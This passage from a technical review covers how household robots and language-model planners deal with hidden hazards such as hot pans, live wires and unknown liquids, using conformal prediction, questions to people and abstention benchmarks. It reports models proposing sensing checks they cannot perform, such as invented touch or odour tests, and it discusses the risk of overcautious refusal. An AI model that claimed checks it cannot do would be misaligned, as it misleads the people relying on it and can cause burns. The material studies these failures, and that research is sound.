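The same scheme could handle a hot pan. This adaptation is illustrative, and Yuan and Holladay did not test it.

| What the robot knows | CheckedCool | IsCool | What it may do |
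|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | absent | absent | Measure the pan |
| Cool enough | present | present | Hand it over |
| Too hot | present | absent | Use a trivet, or wait |

Suppose the robot can hand over the pan only if IsCool is true, meaning that the bare metal handle is below 51 °C. Its first plan is to measure the pan's temperature, pick it up and hand it over. If the thermometer reads 80 °C, the planner removes the handover and can have the robot set the pan on a trivet instead, or wait for it to cool. Similarly, when Yuan and Holladay's robot finds that a container it needs empty is full, it pours out the contents before continuing.

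The optimism is safe for the handover, because only a real measurement can make IsCool true while the robot is working. But if only the handover requires IsCool, the first plan could have the robot carry the pan across a room full of people before measuring it. Moving the pan near anyone should therefore also require the measurement.

Yuan and Holladay's planner needs two further changes to handle heat. First, it treats every test as error-free, but a thermometer sometimes fails to detect a hot pan. The robot should set IsCool only when the reading leaves the chance that the pan is hot below the robot's threshold for acting. Second, the planner keeps every test result and will not repeat a test that came out negative. A robot that has waited for a pan to cool must therefore delete CheckedCool so that it can measure again.

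In Yuan and Holladay's simulations, this planner completed 152 of 160 trials, while a version that planned from scratch after every surprise completed 145. In the hardest container task, they completed 19 and 13 of 20 trials, respectively. When both succeeded, this planner was faster on average in seven of the eight settings, by up to 65%. Both versions used the same tests, so the comparison measures the benefit of repairing a plan, not the benefit of checking. The trials did not record harm, and the real robot was used only in a few demonstrations.

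The robot's test for movement is the part most relevant to safety. A guarded touch needs both the force limit and the retreat. The push can still shift the object, and the planner allows for this by updating the object's position. But shifting a pan full of hot oil could cause an accident, so the push would need its own precondition, such as that the pan is empty.

### A closer look, then a model, then a person

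Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, study *visual grounding*, in which a robot finds the object that an instruction refers to. In their example, a robot sent to fetch hairspray would pick up disinfectant by mistake. They estimate how reliable each answer from a vision-language model (VLM) is by using the VLM's record on similar past cases rather than its own confidence.

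Zhang and colleagues describe a series of checks for uncertain objects. The robot picks up the object, holds it in front of the camera for a closer view and asks a vision-language model (VLM) to confirm what it is. If the VLM is still unsure or finds a mismatch, the robot asks a person. This saves the person from answering easy questions, but the researchers used these checks only in a demonstration. In the measured trials, a human evaluator answered the robot directly, and the researchers assumed that the answers were reliable.

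Those trials, 70 for each method, gave a real robot instructions such as "pick all medical objects". GPT-5.1 failed 29 times when it chose the actions by itself, mostly because it committed to the wrong object without asking enough. The main version of the new system failed 10 times, and a simpler version, which used GPT-5.1 to word its questions, failed twice. The trials measured task success, but they have some bearing on safety, since mistaking one bottle for another can put a flammable spray beside a flame.

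The system's scoring would have to change for hazards. It deducts 5 points for picking up the wrong object and 2 for asking a question, so a mistake is only 2.5 times as bad as a question, whereas a burn in the pan example is 100 times as bad. The order of checks would also have to change, because the system starts by lifting the object. For a pan of oil or an open bottle, the robot should move its camera closer instead. When checking for heat, it should also skip the VLM unless the closer view shows something new, such as a light on the hob, and go on to a thermometer or a person.

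### Two looks with the same error

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) explain in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* that repeated photographs from the same spot soon stop helping, because the unchanged surroundings cause the same mistake again. Their robot searched buildings for doors and signs, and learned how closely readings from nearby positions agreed. It then chose the route with the lowest total penalty, which combined a penalty for travel with the expected penalty for accepting a false detection or rejecting a real one. A detour was worthwhile only if the new viewpoint was likely to provide new evidence. This method improved detection in simulated and real trials.

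The thermometer from the pan example shows how much a shared error matters. It misses 5% of hot pans and gives a false alarm for 10% of cold ones, so one "cold" reading lowers a 15% chance of a hot pan to 0.97%. Suppose the robot then measures again from the same spot. Because the same reflection affects both readings, the second repeats the first 80% of the time (an invented figure) and is independent the rest of the time.

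If the pan is hot and the first reading missed it, the second will miss it too with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81, instead of 0.05. If the pan is cold, the second reading will agree with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, instead of 0.9. After two "cold" readings, the chance that the pan is hot is

0.0097 × 0.81 / (0.0097 × 0.81 + 0.9903 × 0.98) ≈ 0.80%.

| | Independent readings | Correlated readings |
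|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hot pan after two "cold" readings | 0.05% | 0.80% |
| Expected loss that the second reading saves | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| The same, minus the reading's cost of 0.5 | 0.21 | −0.36 |

The second reading is worth taking only if it is independent of the first. A robot that wrongly assumes independence also becomes overconfident. It estimates a 0.05% chance that the pan is hot and hands it over, believing the risk is within the 0.1% limit suggested earlier, when the true chance is 0.8%.

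Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when their robot looked at a scene again after moving something. Counting each view as new evidence made the robot overconfident, so they take a weighted average of the old and new estimates. Averaging prevents false confidence but adds no information. To get new information, the robot has to change whatever might have caused the error, by measuring from another angle, aiming at a matt part of the pan or using a different kind of sensor.

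### Measuring the wrong thing

Sometimes the sensor measures something other than the property. An infrared thermometer measures radiation, and polished steel gives off only about a tenth as much as a perfect emitter at the same temperature. It also reflects radiation from the room. If the thermometer assumes a perfect emitter, its reading is roughly

T_reading⁴ = 0.1 × T_pan⁴ + 0.9 × T_room⁴,

with temperatures in kelvin. For a pan at 180 °C in a room at 20 °C, this gives about 50 °C. The robot would conclude that the handle was just below the 51 °C limit, and more readings would agree.

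Software can lose temperature information that the sensor captured. *ThermoAct* converts its thermal images into colours that run from 20 °C to 35 °C. This suits its cups of warm water, which were at 28 to 32 °C, but anything hotter than 35 °C presumably gets the brightest colour, whether it is at 40 °C or 180 °C. A robot could use such an image to confirm that a pan is below 35 °C, but not to tell when it has cooled to 51 °C. On the cooling curve from earlier, it would therefore wait about 35 minutes instead of 25. *Thermo-VLA* (2026) makes the related criticism that processing these colours like an ordinary picture leaves the temperature poorly connected to the robot's movements.

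Tests by handling can also miss the property that matters. A robot that tests whether objects are fixed by pushing them with 10 newtons would classify a heavy pot as fixed, even if anyone could slide it by pushing harder. Yuan and Holladay's robot weighs a container to decide whether it is empty, so it could classify a bottle that used to hold white spirit as empty while the bottle is still full of flammable vapour.

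### When a result goes out of date

A correct reading can also become outdated. If a pan has cooled since it was read as "hot", the old reading delays the robot but hurts nobody. An old "cold" reading is more dangerous because the pan may have heated up since. An empty 1.5 kg steel pan needs about 23 kilojoules to go from 20 °C to 51 °C, and a 2-kilowatt hob can supply that in 12 seconds, or 23 seconds if half the heat escapes. Robots can take much longer than this between a check and the action that depends on it. In Yuan and Holladay's harder movability task, successful trials averaged more than eight minutes, and the robot was moving for nearly three of them.

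The planner should store each result with the events that would invalidate it. It should cancel IsCool if somebody turns on the hob under the pan, or if the pan is near a heat source and out of the robot's view for more than a few seconds. The robot can avoid most of these cases by moving the pan off the hob before measuring it, then handing it over straight away.

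## When should the robot ask a person, and how can it know when?

A thermometer or voltage tester cannot identify the liquid in an unmarked bottle, but the person who filled it may remember. In the pan example, asking was the best response when the pan was between 12% and 24% likely to be hot. That range depends on the robot's probability being accurate and the person answering wrongly only 2% of the time. A method called *conformal prediction* uses past cases to decide when to ask, and it works even if the robot's probabilities are badly calibrated.

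### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this approach for robots that use a language model as their planner. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, which stands for anything not on the list.
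2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. Every option whose confidence reaches a cut-off goes into a *prediction set*.
4. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the set, and the person stops the robot if the right action is missing.

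The developer sets the cut-off using past cases in which somebody recorded the right action. Each case's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. With 19 past cases and an accepted error rate of 10%, the developer takes the (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18th smallest score. A new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 old ones, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of scoring above the 18th. If the 18th score is 0.7, the model's confidence in the right action will be at least 0.3 in at least 90% of new cases. The set therefore includes every action with a confidence of at least 0.3.

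Suppose someone asks for the pan, and the model gives "hand over" 0.55 and "set on a trivet" 0.35. Both enter the set, so the robot asks. If the scores were 0.75 and 0.15, only "hand over" would enter the set, and the robot would hand over the pan without asking.

The 0.55 does not have to be an accurate probability. An overconfident model gets high scores on the past cases it got wrong. Those scores lower the confidence an action needs to enter the set, so the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E. The robot still met the 85% target, with 87% of plans correct, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for their main model.

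Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at each step of a task does not guarantee good calibration for the whole task. KnowNo addresses this by giving each past task a single score, taken from the step where the model had the least confidence in the right action. The error allowance then covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee holds only on average, so it can mislead when a property is hidden. For example, 99 past pans might all have looked alike, though 94 were cold and five were hot. The model cannot tell them apart, so it always gives "hand over" a probability of 0.95 and "set on a trivet" 0.04. The cold pans score 0.05 and the hot ones 0.96. With a 10% error allowance, the developer takes the 90th smallest score, which is 0.05, so only "hand over" enters the set. The robot never asks and hands over every hot pan, yet it still meets its target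 because about 95% of the pans are cold.

With a 5% allowance, the developer takes the 95th smallest score, which is 0.96. Both actions now enter the set, so the robot asks about every pan. No setting makes it ask about only the hot ones. For the robot to ask about dangerous objects, the allowance has to be small compared with their share of all objects, but the robot then also asks about everything that looks like them.

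A small allowance also requires many past cases. To keep errors to the 0.1% limit suggested earlier, a developer needs at least 999. With fewer, the rule requires a score higher than any on the list, so the robot has to ask every time. With KnowNo's 400 cases, the smallest usable allowance is about 0.25%. Any set of cases, even one of 999, may be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues used a stricter version of the rule, which gives 99% confidence that the target holds given the particular cases they collected.

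The new cases must also resemble the old ones, so a cut-off set with data from family kitchens may fail in a restaurant. Someone must also know what was safe in each past case. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, but a developer labelling pans would have to measure the temperature of each one. A developer who worked from photographs would label many hot pans "hand over" because the heat wouldn't be visible. The guarantee would then cover how often the robot agrees with those labels, not how often its choices are safe.

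### Counting harm instead of errors

KnowNo counts a burn and a wrongly chosen spoon as one error each. *Conformal risk control* replaces the count of errors with a loss that can be larger for worse outcomes. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced the method, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a version of its rule that we can write as

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

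λ is a caution setting, and at a higher λ the robot handles fewer objects without asking. Lᵢ(λ) is the loss the robot would have caused in past case i at that setting, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the average loss the developer will accept. The developer picks the lowest λ that satisfies the inequality. Adding B amounts to assuming the next case will turn out as badly as possible.

In an invented example, a burn counts as a loss of 100, a small cut counts as 10, and the developer accepts an average loss of 1 per object. The losses across 999 past cases can then total at most 1,000 − 100 = 900, which is equal to nine burns or 90 small cuts. A rule that only counted errors would treat 90 cuts as ten times worse than nine burns.

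The method needs more data when the possible harm is more severe. If the robot also works near wires and a shock counts as 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 past cases, even if none of them went wrong. Until the developer has that many, the robot has to ask or take precautions every time.

The method also requires that more caution never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. A developer therefore cannot simply add the nuisance of each question to the loss, because a more cautious robot asks more questions. The paper's remedy is to replace each loss with the highest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This works well only if caution rarely does harm, so it would not help with the unmarked bottle beside the burning curtain, where holding back can also kill. *Conformal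 Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which means roughly that one extra case hardly changes the result. Losses that sometimes rise with caution can still qualify if the method is stable.

### How often the robots asked

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) gave the planner a library of 400 worked examples. For each one, people supplied the right options and a language model wrote an explanation of why they were right. When a new instruction arrives, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples and reasons about the new case before rating its options.

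Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) retrained the planner itself in *CoFineLLM*. Their training adds a penalty when the set contains both the right action and its strongest alternative. The penalty is the amount by which the planner's confidence in the alternative exceeds the cut-off. They tested the planner mainly in a simulated grid, where it moved keys, balls and boxes.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot's movements, in a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering. The robot generates ten possible movements, and a *world model* predicts the camera images that would follow each one. A VLM describes those results in words and rates how well each description fits the instruction. If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains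 only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over the arm and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues set the cut-off with 80 past cases and tested the method on 40 new ones.

| Reported by | System and test | Target | Success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | KnowNo, sorting toy food with a real arm | 75% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Ren and colleagues | KnowNo, real robot in an office kitchen | 85% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
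| Liang and colleagues | KnowNo, kitchen instructions with safety risks | 85% | 84.5% | 77.5% of tasks |
| Liang and colleagues | Introspective Planning, same instructions | 85% | 87.5% | 63.0% of tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | CoFineLLM, simulated grid | 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% of steps |
| Yuan and colleagues | Policy steering, putting a cup in a bin | 85% | 85% | 6% of steps |

Success means different things in these tests. Ren and colleagues counted finished tasks. KnowNo's plans were right 76% and 87% of the time, which met both planning targets, but the robot sometimes failed to carry out a good plan, and the guarantee does not cover those failures. Liang and colleagues counted a success whenever the set contained what the person wanted. The 85% for policy steering is the rate after the robot had learned from people's corrections. Before that, it succeeded in 85% of trials with clear instructions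 and 65% with ambiguous ones.

The help rates depend heavily on the tasks. The robot that sorted toy food finished only 38% of its trials without help, because its instructions deliberately left out some of the person's preferences. When it could ask, it did so at least once in 92% of trials. CoFineLLM's help rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.7% for the same planner after ordinary training. This advantage shrinks as the target rises, and a robot that handles hot pans needs a high target. At a target of 85%, the help rates were 1.0% and 3.7%, but at 96% they were 13.3% and 14.4%.

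Liang and colleagues also wrote three kinds of safety-critical cases. In the first, someone asks the robot to microwave a bowl when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl. Only the plastic bowl is safe, so the robot need not ask. In the second, there is also a ceramic bowl, so two bowls are safe and the robot should ask which to use. In the third, the instruction is clear but unsafe, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

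In tests, KnowNo asked in 51.3% of cases where the task was already clear, compared with 6.4% for Introspective Planning. KnowNo chose an unsafe action without asking in 1.0% of cases and Introspective Planning in 1.5%, but that is a difference of one case in 200, so it does not show that either is safer. A version of Introspective Planning without conformal prediction did better than both, with 96.5% success and 0.5% unsafe choices, but it offers no guarantee.

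A good overall success rate can hide a poor record when the robot does not ask. In these tests, when KnowNo acted without asking, its choice was overconfident or wrong 35.3% of the time. The person's help counted towards success, which offset these errors in the overall rate. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for models that answer questions, by guaranteeing a minimum share of correct answers among those the model gives. The calculation is essentially Bayes' rule. Suppose 80% of a robot's plans are right, and it acts on the half it is most confident about. If that half includes 60% of the right plans, then 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 96% of the plans it acts on are right.

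That improvement depends on the robot being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which is impossible with identical pans. The bowls in Liang and colleagues' cases are different, because the planner knows which one is metal. They warn that their method does not distinguish types of uncertainty, and that using it in safety-critical systems could lead to unsafe behaviour.

Training a planner to ask less could backfire when the property is hidden. Most pans are cold, so CoFineLLM would usually penalize the planner for including "set on a trivet" in the set alongside "hand over". The planner could learn to leave out the trivet option, and its remaining errors would then occur with the few pans that are hot. Nobody appears to have tested this.

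Policy steering has a more promising feature. Before rating the movements, the VLM lists what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is. It then combines its ratings as

P(y) = Σ_θ P(y | θ) · P(θ),

where y is an action and θ a possible meaning. A developer could let θ stand for "hot" and "cold" instead. If the pan has a 10% chance of being hot, and a hot pan should always go on the trivet, the trivet gets a rating of at least 0.1, and the planner cannot lose sight of the danger. The robot would still need a source for the 10%. The world model would not supply it, because it predicts camera images, and handing over a hot pan looks like handing over a cold one until someone gets burned.

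### When the person is wrong or does not know

KnowNo's guarantee depends on the person always giving the right answer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out human error and cases where the person supplies information about what the robot observes. Both matter for hidden properties. If the robot asks "Shall I hand you the pan or put it on the trivet?", a person who wrongly believes the pan is cold will choose the handover.

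*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that answers can be wrong. It compares the expected costs of acting, asking and sensing, and treats a sensor as another source the robot can ask, whose reliability is based on its measured accuracy. But a script supplied the human's answers in the experiments, so the results do not show how reliable people are.

In the pan example, we can find out how reliable a person has to be. If the person answers wrongly with probability e, the expected loss of asking is

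1 + 2e + (2 + 96e)p.

At p = 20%, the expected loss of asking is 1.4 + 21.2e, where e is the person's error rate. This is lower than the loss of 2 from guarding only if e is below about 2.8%, so the assumed 2% leaves little room for carelessness. Suppose the person says "it's fine" without thinking in one answer out of ten, and otherwise has the same 2% error rate. The expected loss of asking then rises from 1.82 to 3.74, so the robot should use the trivet without asking.

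The person may also say they don't know. This is better than a wrong guess, but the robot has then lost 1 by asking and must still guard the pan, which brings the total loss to 3. At p = 20%, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of hearing "I don't know" is below about 15%. The robot should therefore ask someone likely to know, such as whoever cooked dinner, rather than someone who has just come home.

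Voltage is the hardest case, because people cannot see it either. Someone who says the power is off may have switched off the wrong breaker, so their statement cannot replace the lock and test that the electrical rule requires. The robot should still act on a warning that the wire is live, since keeping away does little harm if the warning is wrong.

### What to ask

The robot should ask about something the person is likely to know. "When did anyone last cook with the black pan?" is better than "Is the pan safe?" because the person can answer from memory instead of guessing. The robot can also use the answer to estimate the pan's temperature. If the heat went off ten minutes ago, the cooling curve from earlier gives about 102 °C. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) cites evidence that questions about the specific difficulty work better than requests to reword the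 instruction.

The table gives an example for each property. If the person does not know, the robot takes the guarded action for that property.

| Hidden property | Question |
|---|---|
| Heat | "When did anyone last cook with the black pan?" |
| Voltage | "Do you know of any bare wires behind the cooker?" |
| Sharpness | "Is there a knife under this cloth?" |
| Flammability | "Who filled the clear bottle by the sink, and with what?" |

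The robot should also say why it is asking and what it will do with the answer, for example: "I can't tell whether this pan is hot. If you're not sure, I'll put it on the trivet." The person can then easily answer "I'm not sure" and knows that a careless "it's fine" could lead to a burn.

A list of choices is quicker to answer than an open question, but it can lead the person to a wrong answer. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reviews work in which prediction sets improved people's decisions, along with concerns that people may do worse if they have to choose from a machine's list. If the robot asks whether a bottle holds water or vinegar, the person may pick one of them and not mention white spirit. The robot should allow other answers, as KnowNo does with its fifth option.

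### How many questions are too many?

A household robot that made 200 decisions a day would ask 116 questions at KnowNo's rate of 58%, and about 19 at CoFineLLM's rate of 9.7%. An ordinary home should have fewer ambiguous instructions than these tests, but a robot that asked about every possible hidden property could easily exceed both figures. Frequent questions can overload a human operator, according to the survey of robot communication.

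Questions do not always feel like a burden, though. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared ways of teaching a household robot about people's belongings. Participants rated their workload at 3.13 out of 7 when they decided for themselves what to tell the robot, and at 3.01 and 3.09 in two versions where the robot asked questions. The differences were not statistically significant. When the robot asked, participants worried less about leaving something out. They also found the questions easy, with 78% of difficulty ratings at 1 or 2 out of 7. But these people had set out to teach the robot, and someone who is cooking or looking after a child may be less patient.

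The effect may also depend on the type of question. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024), a study of robots that help people eat, varied the difficulty of the questions and whether people answered by choosing from a list, drawing a box around the food or explaining in their own words. The researchers measured people's workload after each question and used the data to build a model to predict it, so that the robot can consider the person's current workload before asking again.

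There is less evidence about what happens when a robot keeps asking for help over weeks or months. *Help, Anyone?* (2016) observed that many studies assume a robot needs help only once, and set out to study whether people keep helping the same robot, and who helps when several people are present. For a robot that asks about hazards, the bigger worry is that people will keep answering but stop checking the object before they do.

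Even a small decline in attention would matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each question that day. For a pan that is 20% likely to be hot, guarding becomes better than asking after nine questions. Each question therefore also makes later answers less useful, so the robot should save its questions for decisions where it has no easy guarded action. It should also remember the answers. If someone says a bottle holds white spirit, the robot can label it and never ask again unless somebody refills it.

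### While the robot waits

The robot should be in a safe state before it asks, because the answer may take a while. A robot holding a pan that may be hot should put it down safely first. If the robot has found a bare wire, it should keep people away from the wire while it asks. While it waits, it can do other work that does not depend on the answer.

The robot must not treat silence as permission. It should set a time limit, and if nobody has answered by then, it should take the guarded action or decline. How long it should wait depends on the property. If the heat is off and nobody needs the pan soon, the robot loses little by waiting, but it should close an open bottle of solvent before asking. An answer can also go out of date, as a thermometer reading can.

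When a robot cleans the house during the day, there will often be nobody home to ask. If it finds an unmarked bottle that is safe to leave where it is, it can finish the rest of the kitchen and put all its questions in one message for the evening. If a danger cannot wait, such as a smell of gas or a smoking socket, the robot should raise the alarm immediately instead of sending a question.

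## Do current models hold back when they cannot know?

Sometimes nobody can answer the robot's question, no check would settle it, and no precaution would let the robot do the task safely. The robot must then either act or decline. If p is the probability of danger, H the harm and D the loss from leaving the task undone, the robot should decline when pH > D, which is the same as p > D/H.

In the pan example without a trivet, a burn has a penalty of 100 and declining has a penalty of 5, so the threshold for declining is 5%. The threshold was 57% earlier because the robot could ask someone who usually knew the answer. With a thermometer but nobody to ask, it would be 43%.

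Of the four properties, voltage is the one a robot is most likely to be unable to check. Suppose someone asks it to tuck a loose bare wire back behind the cooker. The robot cannot lock off the circuit, the person cannot see whether the wire is live, and a metal gripper cannot safely hold a live wire. Leaving the wire where it is and keeping people away causes little inconvenience, so the robot should decline.

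In other cases, leaving the task undone is itself dangerous. If oil is smoking in a pan, a robot that will not turn off the hob because the knob might be hot accepts a likely fire to avoid a damaged fingertip. D is then larger than pH, so the robot should turn the knob.

Declining also does not prevent the harm if the person then does the task carelessly. Suppose a pan is 20% likely to be hot, and half of people fetch it with bare hands when their robot refuses to. If a refusal counts as a loss of 5 and a burn as a loss of 100, the expected loss of declining is 5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 15, against 20 for handing the pan over. If the robot explains that the pan may be hot, and only one person in 20 then fetches it with bare hands, the loss from declining falls to 6. These figures are invented, but they show why a robot should give its reason when it declines.

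### Doing the safe part

A robot can often decline one step and complete the rest. If someone asks it to sweep the kitchen and it finds a bare wire behind the cooker, it can sweep everywhere else and report, "I didn't sweep behind the cooker because there is a bare wire there and I can't tell whether it is live."

*LCO* (2026), a paper on making language-model agents safer, applies a similar standard. It uses a language model to compare two agents that face simulated errors, obstacles or misleading feedback. Under the grading instructions, an agent may skip the unsafe parts of a task and notify the user, as long as it completes the other steps correctly, but it should not take a risky action to get round an obstacle.

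Before starting, the planner also has to check whether doing only the part of a task that seems safe would leave a hazard. Suppose someone asks the robot to fetch an unmarked bottle from the shed and fill an oil lamp from it. If the robot fetches the bottle but then declines to pour, it has brought a possibly flammable liquid into a kitchen with a gas ring. It should leave the bottle in the shed until somebody identifies the contents.

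### How often planners abstain

Early tests of robot planners, such as SafeAgentBench (2024), focused on tasks with known hazards. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless instructions that a robot cannot or should not carry out as given. Its test, RoboAbstention, contains 6,069 instructions based on 1,250 images, 250 from each of five robotics datasets.

They built it in three stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a VLM, listed the objects in each image with their properties and positions. Fixed rules then searched the list for problems, such as two objects that match the same description. Finally, software filled in one of 171 sentence templates to produce an instruction. This makes each case easy to inspect, but if the VLM overlooked a mug, the test could wrongly treat a request for the mug as impossible.

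The instructions fall into eight categories. The last column of the table averages the abstention rates of the six main models.

| Category | Example | Instructions | Average abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | Hand over a rubber duck that is not there | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Subjective intent | Hand over the person's favourite drink | 242 | 25.0% |
| Contradictory instructions | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7% |
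| Missing capability | Say whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Underspecified intent | Move "that" over "there" | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6% |
| Physical infeasibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3% |
| Ambiguous referent | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 420 | 2.6% |

Each model received the image, the instruction and a description of its abilities, and wrote what it would do. GPT-5.4 Mini then classified each answer as acting or abstaining. Refusing, asking for clarification and proposing a different task all counted as abstaining. On a sample of 200 answers, its labels matched those of human annotators 97.5% of the time. Before discussion, the four annotators had all agreed on only 180 of these answers, so it is not always obvious whether an answer counts as acting or abstaining.

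Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B had the lowest rate, 9.2%.

A low abstention rate is not always a sign of bad judgement. If someone asks for a wooden block and either of two would probably do, asking which one may cause more trouble than picking one. If the robot has a 50% chance of picking the wrong block, and correcting the mistake takes as much effort as asking, guessing takes half as much extra effort on average. RoboAbstention still counts the guess as a failure because it does not weigh the harm from a mistake. It also deliberately excludes hazardous objects from its requests for things missing from the scene.

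### When the robot lacks the sense it needs

The category closest to hidden properties is missing capability. Yeke and colleagues assumed that the robot had only a camera and a gripper, and gave it instructions that required another sense, such as smell, hearing or temperature. The table shows how often each model abstained on these 1,067 instructions and on the whole test.

| Model | Missing capability | Whole test |
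|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no extra reasoning | 25.6% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 16.5% | 12.5% |

Even the best model went ahead in more than half of these cases. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 abstained at similar rates overall, but Mini abstained three times as often as the full model in the missing-capability cases.

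The results do not separate temperature from the other senses, so a model's rate for heat could be much higher or lower than the figure in the table. The list of senses did not include voltage.

These instructions were also easier than "hand me the pan" in one way. A request to pick up the warm cup mentions temperature, so the model only has to notice that it cannot measure it. With the pan, the robot can complete the handover using just its camera and gripper, so the model must first realise that temperature matters. A model could therefore do well on missing capability and still hand over a hot pan.

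More reasoning reduced abstention overall. Yeke and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 Mini at four levels of reasoning effort, with these results:

| Reasoning effort | Missing referent | Underspecified intent | Missing capability | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 14.2% |
| Low | 9.4% | 8.2% | 40.9% | 14.8% |
| Medium | 7.0% | 5.9% | 30.1% | 11.6% |
| High | 4.6% | 5.1% | 24.7% | 9.8% |

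Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model with more time to reason finds a plausible plan or workaround instead of recognising that it should not act. But nearly all of the overall decline between no reasoning and high effort came from instructions that were underspecified or referred to something that was not there. When the robot lacked a capability it needed, a little reasoning helped considerably, but high effort brought the rate back to about where it started. These results are a reason to test each reasoning setting on hidden properties, but they do not show that reasoning makes a robot less careful about them.

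The researchers also ran 100 of the instructions ten times on each main model, and every model sometimes changed its answer. A robot that declines an instruction in one test may carry it out the next day, so a safety test should repeat each case.

### Checks that the robot cannot perform

Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe what GPT-5.4 did each time it failed to abstain and group similar failures. The largest group contained 964 cases in which GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible targets without asking.

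A smaller group of 188 "tactile workaround" cases is more relevant here. In these, the model proposed a physical test for something it could not see, such as squeezing an object to find out whether it was soft. The robot had no sense of touch, so it would have learned nothing by squeezing. In another 103 cases, the model invented a longer sensing procedure, such as carrying an item to an odour sensor that did not exist. In 88 more, it invented a direct check, such as listening for a buzzing sound.

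Reviewers can easily miss these plans because they resemble the checks that a careful robot should make. "I will touch the handle, and if it is cool, I will hand you the pan" would be a reasonable plan for a robot with a temperature probe. If the gripper has no probe, the touch produces no reading, and software that treats the absence of a warning as a sign that the handle is cool will have the robot hand over the pan.

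A developer can prevent this without improving the model. The planner can have a fixed list of the robot's sensors, and a separate program can reject any plan that uses a sensor not on the list. The program should also require a reading before the plan continues, like the rule that only a real measurement can make IsCool true.

RoboAbstention makes a similar distinction in its grading. It counts a model as abstaining if the model answers that it cannot determine the temperature and so will not pick up the cup, and as acting if the model answers that it will check the temperature and pick up the cup if it is cool. Scoring the second answer this way is fair for a robot with only a camera and a gripper, but for a robot with a thermometer, it would penalise the best response in the pan example over a wide range of probabilities.

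### What a better prompt can do

The low rates depend partly on how the researchers worded the task. In the standard prompt, they asked the model to be "concise and action-oriented" and to describe how it would complete the task. They did not mention that it could abstain.

Yeke and colleagues then tried other prompts on a subset of 1,000 instructions. One added permission to abstain and a list of situations that call for it. Another gave a worked example from each of the eight categories, plus one example of an instruction the robot should carry out. A third combined the two.

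| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Permission and list | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

So the models can recognise most of these problems, and a developer should tell them that they can abstain. Even with the best prompt, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 still acted on about 64 of the 1,000 instructions and GPT-5.4 Mini on about 114.

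The prompts also describe the test's own categories. The list includes instructions that require "feeling temperature", and one example is a request to pick up a warm cup, where the given answer is that the robot cannot tell which cup is warm. The improvement may be smaller for problems that nobody has listed. A description of what might be uncertain was much less useful in Fang and Ke's block-stacking simulation, where a planner had to gather missing information instead of just writing that it was missing.

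Every instruction in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The test therefore cannot measure how many ordinary requests a robot would refuse when given the cautious prompts.

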